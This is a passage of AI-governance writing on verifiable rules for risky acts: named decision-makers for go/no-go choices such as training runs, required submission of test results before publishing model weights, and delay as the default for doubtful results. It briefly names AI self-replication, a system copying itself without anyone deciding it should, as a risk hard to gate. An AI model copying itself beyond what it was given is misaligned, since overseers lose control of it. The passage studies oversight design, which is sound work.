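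A rule about an act can also require a named person to decide whether to do it and to answer for that decision afterwards. Koessler and colleagues suggest that much of the risk from advanced AI may come from a small number of "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. This approach works less well for self-replication, since a system may copy itself without anyone deciding that it should. In that case, the check has to come earlier, when someone gives the system the access it would need.

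Rivals could go further and forbid the act unless a check has taken place. For example, a developer might have to send its test results to an agreed body before publishing a model's weights. Rivals could still argue about what the results meant, but whether the developer had sent them is a yes-or-no question, like whether a country had declared a training run under Daley's scheme. Once the weights were public, a rival could also repeat the tests itself, which it couldn't do after a private act such as giving an agent unsupervised access.

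Negotiators would still need a rule for doubtful results. For open weights, the best default is probably to wait, because a developer can publish a model a month late but can't withdraw it once it's published.
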